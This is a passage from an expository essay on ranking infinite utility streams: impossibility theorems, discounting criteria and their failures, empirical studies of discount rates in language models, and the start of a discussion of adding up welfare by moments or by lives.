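This result applies to any agent that satisfies the VNM axioms, because such an agent has a real-valued utility function. If its possible histories include every endless sequence of successes and failures, it can't both treat all days equally and value every extra success. An agent that does both must violate one of the axioms, most likely continuity, which concerns mixtures of lotteries rather than distances between streams.

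### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A ranking can still exist without such a function. Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen proposed the *Suppes–Sen grading principle*, which uses only the two conditions. It ranks stream x at least as high as stream y if swapping finitely many of x's levels gives a stream at least as good as y in every period. The rule leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it can't compare (3, 0, …) with (1, 1, …) when the later levels are the same, because no swap makes either stream at least as good as the other in every period.

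In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that we can extend this partial ranking to a complete and transitive one that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The proof uses Edward Szpilrajn's lemma that every partial ranking of this kind has a complete extension. The lemma relies on the *axiom of choice*, which allows mathematicians to pick one element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. The proof therefore shows that a suitable ranking exists but doesn't specify how it orders (3, 0, …) and (1, 1, …).

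Lauwers and William Zame showed independently that no better proof is possible. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, uses an argument about random streams. Suppose we fill in two streams by tossing a fair coin for every period of each, and the ranking is regular enough for "the first stream is better" to have a probability. Reordering finitely many periods never changes which stream is better, so by a theorem about such events, the probability must be 0 or 1. The two streams come from the same process, so the probability that the second is better must be the same. They can't both be 1, so both are 0, and two random streams are almost certainly tied.

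It follows that one group of equally good streams contains almost every stream. Take a random stream and reverse its first toss. The new stream is just as random, so it almost certainly belongs to the same group. But the two streams differ only in the first period, where one has a 1 and the other has a 0, so the one with the 1 is better by strong Pareto. This is a contradiction, so the ranking can't have been regular enough for the probabilities to exist.

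Sets without a probability of this kind typically come from the axiom of choice. Zame infers that if we replace that axiom with a weaker one that suffices for almost all of economics, we can't prove from the usual axioms of set theory that any complete ranking treats all times equally and satisfies Pareto. Even with the full axiom of choice, we can't define a particular ranking and prove that it meets these conditions. Lauwers concludes that an explicit rule can satisfy at most two of completeness, finite anonymity and Pareto.

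Zame also claimed that equal treatment leaves almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) refutes this with a small change to Svensson's proof. The resulting ranking is complete, and it ties two streams only if one is a finite reordering of the other, which is almost never true of a random pair. Zame wrongly assumed that the union of two sets that are negligible in a certain weak sense must also be negligible. That assumption does hold for regular sets, and the argument about coin tosses uses only those, so the theorems about explicit rules still stand.

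### Stationarity and equal treatment

No real-valued function can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, so we have to weaken strong Pareto to find out whether stationarity causes problems of its own. Asheim and colleagues replace it with *restricted dominance*, the condition that if every period has the same level, lowering the first period's level makes the stream worse. They keep monotonicity and assume that the value of a constant stream changes without jumps over at least some range of levels. They show that stationarity and finite anonymity can't both hold under these assumptions.

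Within a range without jumps, choose levels a and b with a less than b. The stream (a, b, b, …) is worse than (b, b, b, …) and at least as good as (a, a, a, …). So there is a level c, at least a and less than b, for which (a, b, b, …) is exactly as good as (c, c, c, …). The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Put c in front of both streams. By stationarity, (c, a, b, b, …) is as good as (c, c, c, …), and therefore as good as (a, b, b, …).
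2. Swap the first two periods of (c, a, b, b, …). By finite anonymity, (a, c, b, b, …) is also as good as (a, b, b, …).
3. Remove the a from the front of both. By stationarity, (c, b, b, …) is as good as (b, b, b, …).
4. Since c is less than b, this contradicts restricted dominance.

A result of Bhaskar Dutta, cited by Asheim and colleagues, shows how stationarity favors early periods even without a real-valued function. Suppose (0, 1, 0, 1, …) were at least as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, …). By stationarity, the ranking would still hold with a 1 in front of both streams, so (1, 0, 1, 0, …) would be at least as good as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). But strong Pareto ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), so (0, 1, 0, 1, …) would be better than itself, which is impossible. An agent that satisfies stationarity and strong Pareto and can compare the two alternating streams must therefore prefer the one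 that starts with a success. Finite anonymity doesn't rule out this preference, because turning one stream into the other takes infinitely many swaps. *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* finds that stationarity severely limits how far a Paretian ranking can extend finite anonymity.

Asheim and colleagues conjectured that their impossibility result would hold even without the condition on jumps. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026), in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, disprove the conjecture with an explicit function. They list the fractions between 0 and 1, starting with 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. To compare two streams, they take each fraction in turn and count the periods in which each stream's level is below it. At the first fraction where the counts differ, the stream with the lower count is better.

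For example, (0.4, 1, 1, …) has one period below 1/2, while (0.6, 1, 1, …) has none, so the second stream is better. Reordering the periods doesn't change the counts, so the ranking satisfies finite anonymity. Adding the same first period to two streams adds the same 0 or 1 to both counts at each fraction, and an infinite count stays infinite, so the ranking of the two streams doesn't change. The function gives each list of counts a real number by assigning separate intervals to the possible first counts, dividing each interval among the possible second counts, and so on until only one point remains.

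This rule treats all times equally, but a small change in a history can make its evaluation jump. A constant level of 1/2 has no periods below 1/2, while a constant 0.4999 has infinitely many, and a similar jump occurs at each of the other fractions between 0 and 1. The rule also ignores some improvements, as Basu and Mitra's theorem implies it must. It ranks (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 1, 0, 1, …) equally, although the second is better in the first period, because both have infinitely many periods below every fraction on the list.

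### Which requirements can hold together?

Other rules give up different requirements. One compares two streams by their totals up to some date, provided that the stream with the higher total is at least as good in every period after that date. It can't rank two streams if each is better than the other in infinitely many periods.

Another rule uses the lowest level in the stream, or the level that the stream approaches if there is no lowest one. A related rule uses the *limit inferior*, the lowest level that the stream returns to or approaches again and again, so it ignores any finite beginning, however bad.

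Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim's *rank-discounted sum* gives the largest weight to the worst period, the next largest to the second worst, and so on. Periods with levels above the stream's limit inferior don't count. Chichilnisky's rule averages a discounted sum with the level the stream approaches in the long run, so it applies directly only to streams that converge.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Finite anonymity | Stationarity | Continuity | Complete | Explicit |
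|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, with u increasing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Totals up to a date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Svensson's extension | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed | No | Yes | No |
| Lowest level | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit inferior | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-discounted sum | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted sum and long-run level | Yes | No | No | Yes | For streams that approach a level | Yes |
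| Counts below each fraction | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer also depends on which levels a period can have. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, study a weaker Pareto condition, which requires a stream to be better if it is no worse in any period and strictly better in all but finitely many. A real-valued function can satisfy both this condition and finite anonymity exactly when the possible levels contain no set ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest member. When such a function exists, their proof gives an explicit one that also satisfies stationarity. When none exists, every complete ranking that meets the two conditions is non-constructive.

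The levels 1, 2, 3, … contain no copy of the integers, and neither does any finite set of levels. The full set of levels between 0 and 1 does contain one, such as …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. When there is no copy, Dubey and Laguzzi rank histories by counting the periods at the lowest level, then those at the next level, and so on, with fewer being better. A robot that scores only 0 or 1 each day can therefore follow an explicit rule that treats all days equally and prefers endless success to endless failure. It still can't count every single success as an improvement, because Basu and Mitra's proof requires only two levels.

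A proof that a function exists may not provide an explicit rule for calculating it. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show this for *strong equity*, a condition about redistribution. If a worse-off period gains and a better-off one loses but stays ahead, strong equity requires the new stream to rank higher. A real-valued function with this property exists exactly when the set of possible welfare levels is countable, but the general proof doesn't construct the function.

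If every set of possible levels has a lowest member, there is an explicit complete ranking that satisfies both strong equity and strong Pareto. It compares two streams by finding the first period in which only one of them is at the lowest level, and it ranks the other stream higher. If there is no such period, it repeats the comparison with the next level up. This rule ranks (1, 0, …) above (0, 1, …) when the streams are otherwise the same. It therefore favors earlier periods, which is why the Lauwers–Zame result doesn't rule it out.

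### Plans that an agent later abandons

An agent that violates stationarity has to revise either its plans or its way of judging them. Asheim and colleagues distinguish three properties. Stationarity concerns how the agent compares streams at a single date. *Time invariance* means the agent will judge the future tomorrow as it does today, with all dates shifted by a day. *Time consistency* is the dynamic consistency from the third section, applied to streams that agree today. Any two of these properties imply the third, so an agent that isn't stationary can't have both of the others.

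Suppose an agent uses Chichilnisky's rule, discounting by 1/2 each day and giving a weight of 3/4 to the discounted sum and 1/4 to the long-run level. After a first day that is the same either way, it can have two successes followed by endless failure, or two failures followed by endless success. On the first day, it prefers the option that ends in endless success by 1/16. On the second day, the two successes are a day closer and count for more, while the weight of the long-run level is unchanged. If the agent applies the same rule again, it prefers the option with two successes by 1/8 and abandons its plan.

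Such an agent can keep to its plan by changing how it values the future as time passes. With a rank-discounted sum, it then has to remember past welfare levels, because they affect the ranks of future ones. If it judges a history by its lowest welfare level, it becomes indifferent between all futures after a day worse than any that could follow. Treating all times equally can therefore conflict with the memorylessness described in the third section.

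Alternatively, the agent can predict its own changes of mind and choose the best plan that it will carry out. Asheim and colleagues consider this rational, and reject the view that violating stationarity is irrational in itself. But planning in this way can have several stable outcomes, some of them bad. In one of their examples, generations that rank-discount share a stock of capital. Each expects its successors to run the stock down until welfare approaches zero. No generation can prevent this alone, so all its choices seem equally bad to it, including running the stock down further.

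### Rationality, ethics and convenience

Of the conditions here, transitivity has the strongest claim to be a requirement of rationality. Completeness has a weaker claim, as the example of the charity manager in the second section showed. Lauwers defends an incomplete ranking of streams as the result of an unbiased position that leaves options open.

Finite anonymity is an ethical condition when the periods are generations. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". Kenneth Arrow objected that equal treatment can be unfair. If a sacrifice by the first generation brings a small benefit to every later one, the endless gains outweigh any finite loss, so the first generation must give up nearly everything. Lauwers replies that Arrow's case assumes later generations are never worse off than earlier ones.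 If growth gives way to decline, discounting harms people who are already badly off.

For a single agent, finite anonymity means patience. Zame notes that the axioms for a perfectly patient agent are formally the same as those for fairness between generations, so the same theorems apply. But the ethical argument for the axioms doesn't carry over. A robot can be impatient, preferring a delivery today to one tomorrow, without being inconsistent, and it treats nobody unfairly if only its own score is at stake.

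Strong Pareto is harder to classify. If a level measures everything that matters about a period, and periods matter separately, ignoring an improvement looks like a mistake. But an agent that cares about the shape of its history can reasonably reject Strong Pareto. The musician from the first section, for example, might find that one more brilliant note spoils the song. Koopmans's independence axiom rules out all such interactions between periods, and Lauwers, citing Koopmans, treats the axiom as a way to make the problem easier to study.

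Continuity and a real-valued function are mainly technical requirements. A program can compare two lists of counts without turning each into a single number. Explicitness matters more in practice, because an agent can't follow a ranking that nobody can describe. A designer who wants equal treatment of all times therefore has to accept either some unranked pairs or some improvements that don't raise a history's rank.

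How often this matters depends on the choices the agent faces. Every proof above relies on families of streams that differ in infinitely many periods, or on adjustments spread over more and more periods. If all the agent's options differ from some fixed stream in only finitely many periods, adding up the differences gives every option a real number, counts every improvement and treats all periods equally, just as the plain sum does for ten days.

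## How do patient and impatient agents behave?

No rule has every property discussed in the last section, so a designer has to choose which to give up, and that choice changes what the agent does. We compare five criteria that economists and AI researchers use. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the levels in stream x, and let S(x, T) be the sum of the first T levels.

- *Discounted sum*: D(x) = (1−γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …). It gives up equal treatment of periods.
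- *Overtaking*: x is at least as good as y if, from some date on, S(x, T) is never below S(y, T). It gives up completeness.
- *Long-run average*: the value of x is the limit of S(x, T)/T as T grows, or the limit inferior if there is no limit. It gives up strong Pareto.
- *Blackwell optimality*: x is at least as good as y if D(x) is at least D(y) for every discount factor close enough to 1. It gives up completeness, and it breaks some ties in favor of earlier periods.
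- *Chichilnisky's mixture*: the value of x is θD(x) + (1−θ)L(x), where L(x) is the level that x approaches and θ is a weight between 0 and 1. It gives up finite anonymity and stationarity.

Overtaking can't rank (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), because the first stream's running total alternates between one point ahead and one point behind. Both streams have a long-run average of 1. The Blackwell criterion ranks the first stream higher because its discounted sum is larger for every discount factor below 1, although the difference shrinks to zero as the factor approaches 1. For the same reason, it ranks a single success today above a single success tomorrow. It can still fail to rank streams with longer and longer runs of good and bad periods, because their order may keep switching as the factor approaches 1.

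No finite loss changes the long-run average. A million days at 0 followed by endless days at 10 has an average of 10, the same as 10 every day from the start. The agent in Turner's screen example used this criterion.

### A day in the workshop

Suppose a delivery robot makes 10 deliveries a day. It can spend one day in a workshop, delivering nothing, and then make 18 a day forever. When should it go?

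With a discounted sum, never going is worth 10 and going on the first day is worth 18γ, so the robot goes at once if its discount factor is above 5/9 and never goes if it is below. A robot that uses overtaking also goes on the first day. By the end of day three it has made 36 deliveries, compared with 30 for a robot that never goes, and it stays 8 deliveries ahead of a robot that went to the workshop a day later. The Blackwell criterion also favors going at once, because that is the best choice for every discount factor above 5/9.

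A robot that maximizes its long-run average is indifferent between making the visit today and making it in a thousand years, because its average is 18 either way. It may put off the visit every day without ever making a mistake by its own standard, but if it never goes, its average is only 10.

Chichilnisky's mixture has a more serious problem. Let the discount factor be 1/2 and θ be 3/4. Going after n ordinary days is then worth 12 − 0.75/2ⁿ. Going at once is worth 11.25, waiting a day is worth 11.625, and each further day of waiting raises the value slightly. Never going is worth only 10. The long-run part is higher if the robot goes at some point, and the discounted part is higher the later it goes, so there is no best day to go. A robot that applies the rule afresh each morning never goes, and gets the worst of these outcomes.

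The other patient criteria work well here because the robot is in a finite MDP, one with finitely many states and actions. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The argument has three steps:

1. For any fixed discount factor below 1, some policy that assigns one action to each state is optimal. There are only finitely many such policies.
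2. The discounted value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either always equal or equal at only finitely many values of γ.
3. There is therefore a last value of γ at which any two policies change places. Whichever policy is best just above that value remains best all the way up to 1.

In the workshop example, the last crossing is at 5/9. The policy from Blackwell's theorem also has the highest long-run average. It avoids the endless delay because earlier losses break ties between policies with equal averages.

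### Why more patience doesn't save the forest

Lauwers's forest example from the last section compares a constant welfare of 0.25 with plans that destroy the forest, in which n generations live at 0.1, the next n at 1 and everyone afterwards at 0. To find the value of such a plan, let z = γⁿ. The first n generations have a combined weight of 1 − z and the next n have a combined weight of z − z², so the plan is worth

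0.1(1 − z) + (z − z²) = (1 − z)(0.1 + z).

This is highest at z = 0.45, where it equals 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025.

The maximum doesn't depend on the discount factor, because the agent can choose n so that γⁿ is close to 0.45. An agent with a factor of 0.996 is patient enough to prefer the constant stream to the plan with n = 79, which is the best plan at 0.99. But it can choose n = 199, which is again worth about 0.3025, and the forest then disappears after 398 generations instead of 158. For any factor between about 0.22 and 1, some plan that destroys the forest is better than the constant stream.

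Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because there are infinitely many plans. Each plan is worse than the constant stream once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, but the γ required rises as n grows. An agent therefore keeps the forest if it compares each fixed plan with the constant stream as γ approaches 1, but destroys it if it first fixes γ, however close to 1, and then looks for the best plan.

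The overtaking criterion also favors the constant stream. The plan with n = 79 produces a total welfare of 86.9, which the constant stream exceeds from generation 348 onward. The long-run average is 0 for the plan and 0.25 for the constant stream. Under Chichilnisky's mixture, the best destructive plan is worth 0.3025θ and the constant stream is worth 0.25, so the agent keeps the forest if the long-run level has a weight of more than about 17%.

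A designer could also keep discounting but restrict the plans it applies to. Lauwers quotes John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, who called the search for a fair discount rate "a vain one" and suggested using principles of fairness between generations as side conditions. For example, an agent could first discard every plan whose limit inferior is lower than it needs to be, then choose among the rest by discounted sum. In the forest, the first step removes every plan that ends in extinction.

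### A prize that keeps growing

Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth k at step k. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted value is k × 0.9ᵏ. Waiting one more step multiplies this value by 0.9(k+1)/k, which is more than 1 before step 9, equal to 1 at step 9 and less than 1 afterwards. The agent therefore collects at step 9 or 10, which are both worth about 3.49. With a discount factor of 0.99, it waits until step 99 or 100.

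An agent that doesn't discount always gains by waiting one more step, since the prize is worth k at step k and k + 1 at the next. No time to stop is best, and an agent that keeps waiting gets nothing. The overtaking criterion gives the same result, because each plan to collect is worse than the plan to collect one step later. So does the Blackwell criterion, because waiting from step k to step k + 1 is better for every discount factor above k/(k + 1). A single prize has a long-run average of 0 no matter when the agent collects it, so an agent that maximizes the long-run average doesn't care whether it ever collects.

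If the prize stopped growing at step 1,000, an agent that uses overtaking would wait until then and be indifferent between collecting at once and at any later step. The Blackwell criterion would break this tie in favor of step 1,000. If the prize instead grew toward a limit, such as with a value of 1 − 1/k at step k, there would still be no best step. But the agent could decide in advance to accept anything above 0.99, and would lose less than 0.01 compared with any other plan. No such compromise exists for the original prize, because whatever step the agent chooses, some other step is worth more by as large an amount as we like.

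Discounting doesn't always solve the problem either, because it guarantees a best time to consume only if it outpaces growth. Suppose a society has a store of grain that grows by 5% a year, and its welfare equals the amount of grain it eats. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, waiting a year multiplies the value of the grain by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the society eats the grain at once. With a factor of 0.96, the multiplier is 1.008, so the society always gains by waiting another year, and no time to eat is best.

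### Saving and sacrifice

In a 1928 paper, Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. More saving means less consumption now and more later, so a nation that counts all years equally faces a version of the grain problem. Ramsey avoided infinite totals by assuming that welfare has a highest attainable level, which he called *bliss*, and then minimizing the total shortfall from it.

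Suppose the highest possible welfare level, called bliss, is 10. A nation that saves a lot has welfare levels of 4, 7, 9 and then 10 forever, with a total shortfall from bliss of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. A nation that saves less has levels of 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and then 10 forever, with a total shortfall of 12. The first plan is better by 2, although welfare adds up to infinity under both. The overtaking criterion gives the same ranking, because the first plan's running total is ahead by 2 from the sixth year on. This method adds up differences from a fixed stream, here one of endless bliss. The method fails if there is no highest level, or if every plan approaches bliss so slowly that its total shortfall is infinite.

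Ramsey's method ranks plans by their shortfall but doesn't limit how much any one generation may have to sacrifice. Suppose a sacrifice by the first generation raises the welfare of every later generation by 0.001. Without discounting, even a loss of 1,000 is worth accepting, because the total gains match the loss after a million generations and then exceed it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gains are worth 0.001 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 0.099 to the first generation, so it should give up no more than that. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is 0.999. Discounting therefore limits the sacrifice, and the limit grows without bound as the factor approaches 1.

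Kenneth Arrow's objection to such sacrifices, from the last section, also applies to extreme demands on every generation. The second generation is in the same position toward its successors as the first was, so the argument for sacrifice applies to it too. If every generation accepts the argument, each gives up its own welfare for descendants who do the same, and nobody enjoys the result. The growing prize has the same structure, except that here a different generation decides at each step.

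Arrow's objection is about fairness, so it has less force when the same agent makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit. A robot that gives up a thousand deliveries to make one more each day from then on wrongs nobody. When some people sacrifice for others, we can limit the sacrifice without giving people less weight just because they live later. Lauwers describes a rule by Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra under which a lasting improvement for later generations justifies a sacrifice by the present generation only if it remains better off than the later ones. Under this rule, a generation may have to give something up for poorer descendants but not for richer ones.

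### Work, play and two discount factors

So far, each agent has had one attitude to time. Silviu Pitis, in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that values both work and play but discounts them differently. A day of play earns 0.5, and the agent discounts play by 0.5 a day. A day of work earns 0.3, and the agent discounts work by 0.9 a day. The agent adds up the two discounted sums:

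| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

Replacing work with play on the first day gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. Doing so on the second day gains only 0.25 and loses 0.27. The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same calculation, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up always playing, which has the lowest value in the table.

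Pitis shows that the problem is general. Suppose the separate goals and the combined goal all satisfy the VNM axioms and dynamic consistency, and the combined goal is indifferent between two options whenever all the separate goals are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. If two futures are equally good for work but not for play, only play contributes to the difference in their combined value. Delaying both futures by a day multiplies this difference by 0.5, so the combined goal must have a discount factor of 0.5. The same argument with two futures that are equally good for play requires a factor of 0.9. The combined goal can't have both factors, so a consistent combination exists only if the separate goals have the same factor.

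The agent can keep to its original plan if its objective depends on history. After one day, it should multiply the weight of play relative to work by 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. Play is then worth 0.5 × 5/9, or about 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 for work, so the agent works as planned. Pitis adds the required memory to the state, which takes one extra number for each goal. Without memory, the agent couldn't follow the best plan, because the example has only one state and a policy that always takes the same action in it can't play once and then work.

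This kind of consistency can be unfair when the goals belong to different people. Pitis imagines a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who may discount the future differently. If their discount factors were 0.5 and 0.9, the robot would multiply the relative weight of the more impatient person's wishes by 5/9 each day, and after ten days those wishes would have less than 0.3% of their original relative weight. Resetting the weights every day treats both people equally each morning but brings back the procrastination, so Pitis also proposes a strategy that gives up some consistency for fairness between generations.

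### Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers infer a language model's discount factor from its answers, since nobody specifies one directly. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, for example, the model discounts money by half over that delay.

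The resulting curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fits a *hyperbolic* function, in which a delay of t divides a reward by 1 + kt for some constant k. An exponential function, which multiplies the reward by the same factor for each month of delay, fits poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically and reapplies the same curve each day can reverse its preferences, as a procrastinator does. Suppose k is 0.1 per month. A payment of $1,080 in a month is worth $982 now, so the agent prefers $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,080 is worth about $470 now and the $1,000 about $455, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. When the year is over, it prefers the $1,000 again. Combining goals with different discount factors can produce a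 similar curve. An even mixture of 0.5 and 0.9 has a discount factor of 0.70 over the first step and 0.76 over the second, and the factor approaches 0.9 over later steps.

Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic fit that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The curve's shape isn't enough to show this, because the weight also depends on the discount parameter k. With k at 1 per month, a payment five years away retains less than 2% of its value. The researchers also left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the result applies only to models with fairly stable time preferences.

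Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated the discount rate k for language models with a standard 27-question test designed for people. The models had values below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so by this measure they are several times more patient. A reward loses half its value after 77 days at 0.013 and after 200 days at 0.005.

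A different task made models look extremely impatient. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, asked open-weight models to act as unemployed workers. Each day, the worker receives a benefit and a job offer. It can accept the offered wage for life or wait for another offer, with some chance of dying in the meantime. The lowest wage it accepts reveals its discount factor. Suppose the benefit is 100 a day, future offers are 100 or 200 with equal probability, and the worker can't die. A lowest accepted wage of 150 then implies a discount factor of 2/3, and one of 180 implies 8/9.

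The models' average discount factors mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8 a day, a payment a month away retains only about 0.1% of its value, compared with at least 87% for the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different models, but such a large gap suggests that the tasks also measured different things. The job task requires working out what waiting is worth, and a model that can't do this may accept low offers even if it isn't impatient. Some answers, such as accepting a wage below the benefit, fit no discount factor.

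Cook and colleagues also found that the estimates depended on how they described the task. They presented the same problem as a job search and as the sale of a financial asset. The job version raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Even for one model and one description, the estimates typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, which is more variation than a stable time preference would produce.

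Other tests check whether a model treats delay sensibly before assigning it a discount factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gave models choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, required *less* extra money to wait longer, which is the opposite of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as expected, although it discounted weakly over short delays.

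Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models on choices with a deadline. A model could take $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the goal had a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option would pay out in time. A version of Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and the size of the later reward had almost no effect. Only models from leading developers, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. Some smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines.

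Instructions can also change a model's apparent patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that emphasized the present and prompts that emphasized the future. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, chose later rewards under the future-oriented prompts. They only partly adapted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for.

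Researchers can also shift a model's time preferences by changing its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B that separates short-term from long-term answers. Adding this pattern to one layer multiplied the likelihood of long-term answers relative to short-term ones by about 3.4, while stronger interventions made the writing worse. Cook and colleagues used a similar method to raise Phi 4's discount factor to about 0.85, but it didn't work on Gemma 3. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the method to advice about money. It varies the sums while keeping their ratio fixed, so that a reaction to large dollar amounts isn't mistaken for patience.

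These experiments provide some of the evidence that Katja Grace's argument in the second section requires, since they look for preferences inside a system as well as in its behavior. But a pattern that researchers can use to change a model's answers isn't necessarily a goal that the model pursues across situations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the same part of the network also tracks the reliability of a chain of reasoning, which is unrelated. They also found that the model represents time richly, but that this affects its choices only weakly.

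A time preference measured in one task may therefore not carry over to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found this problem with other preferences. They compared models' answers on tests of concern for other people and the environment with how the same models played games of up to five rounds. The answers didn't consistently predict how the models played, but behavior in one game did help predict behavior in another.

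To interpret the games, Abels and colleagues estimated a model's discount factor together with its tendency to plan only one step ahead, repeat itself or choose at random. They did this because a model that never considers later rounds would otherwise look like one with a discount factor of 0. Their method counts each round's change in utility as that round's reward. At a discount factor of 1, these changes add up to the final utility minus the starting utility, so a fully patient player cares only about the final state. Suppose one course of play takes utility from 0 to 4, 3 and then 10, and another takes it from 0 to 6, 8 and then 9. The patient player prefers the first, with a total of 10 against 9. With a factor of 1/2, the totals are 5.25 and 7.25, so the impatient player prefers the second. Under this method, an estimate of a model's patience is also an estimate of how much the path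 matters to it.

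## Should welfare be added up by moments or by lives?

The streams in the last two sections give each period a single level of welfare, without showing whose welfare it is. When a history contains people, we can value it in two ways. We can add up the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, and then add up the moments. Or we can work out how good each complete life is, and then combine the lives.

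Suppose a person could live for eight decades at a welfare of 1 per decade. Alternatively, someone could kill them painlessly after four decades, and a new person could take their place and live for four decades at 1.1 per decade. Nobody else's welfare changes. Adding up moments gives 8 for the long life and 4 + 4.4 = 8.4 for the two short ones, so by this method the killing makes the history better.

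A rule that values complete lives can rank the histories differently. Suppose a life adds value to a history only to the extent that its total welfare exceeds 2, a threshold called a *critical level*. The long life then counts for 8 − 2 = 6, and the two short lives together count for (4 − 2) + (4.4 − 2) = 4.4.

| Rule | One long life | Two short lives |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of moments | 8 | 8.4 |
| Sum of lives, no critical level | 8 | 8.4 |
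| Sum of lives, critical level of 2 | 6 | 4.4 |

The middle row is *total utilitarianism*. It values whole lives but gives the same result as adding up moments, because each life's value is a sum of moments, and a grid of numbers has the same total whether we add it by rows or by columns. The disagreement in this case therefore comes from the critical level, the amount subtracted for each new life. If that level is above 0.4, the welfare gained through the replacement, letting the first person live comes out better.

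### Separability of times and separability of lives

In *The value of living longer*, Broome states the assumptions each method needs. Let a person's condition at a time be their welfare if they are alive, and a marker for nonexistence if they are not.

- *Separability of times*: each time has a value that depends only on everyone's conditions at that time, and these values together determine the value of the history.
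- *Separability of lives*: each life has a value that depends only on that person's conditions at all times, and these values together determine the value of the history.

Broome defends separability of lives in *Separability of Lives*, a chapter of *Weighing Lives* (2004). He finds it plausible because it follows from the principle that the value of a history depends only on how good it is for individual people.

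Longevity is a harder problem for separability of times. Suppose two worlds each have exactly two people alive at every moment, all equally well off, but people live for four years in one world and two years in the other. The worlds look the same at every moment, so separability of times requires us to rank them equally, although most people would prefer the longer lives.

Adding up welfare by moments also ignores equality between lives. Suppose that in one world half the people live at level 1 throughout and half at level 2, while in another everyone lives at level 1 when young and level 2 when old. At every moment in both worlds, half the people are at each level, but only in the second world does everyone have an equally good life.

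Treating a long life expectancy as part of a person's welfare at each moment does not save the moment count, because longer-lived people appear in more moments and so are counted more often. Broome compares two worlds, each with two people alive at any moment. In the first, everyone lives for two years. In the second, one of the two people has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. The life expectancies of the living add up to four years in both worlds, so the adjusted count ranks them equally. But lives are shorter on average in the second world, where every twelve years of life are divided among eight people instead of six.

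Someone could deny that longevity matters in this way. On this view, which Broome calls *separatism*, only the pieces of welfare matter, not how they are divided among lives. If one person dies and another appears who enjoys the same welfare the first would have had, that is just as good as the first person's survival. Broome rejects separatism as implausible but grants that it could have a philosophical basis, since it is an extreme version of Derek Parfit's view that personal identity isn't what matters.

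### Charging for each new life

Broome shows in *Population, separability, and discounting* that a critical level can make longevity count without giving up separability of times. The value of a history is the sum of wᵢ − n over everyone who ever lives, where wᵢ is a person's lifetime welfare and n is the critical level. We can subtract n at a particular moment, such as the person's birth.

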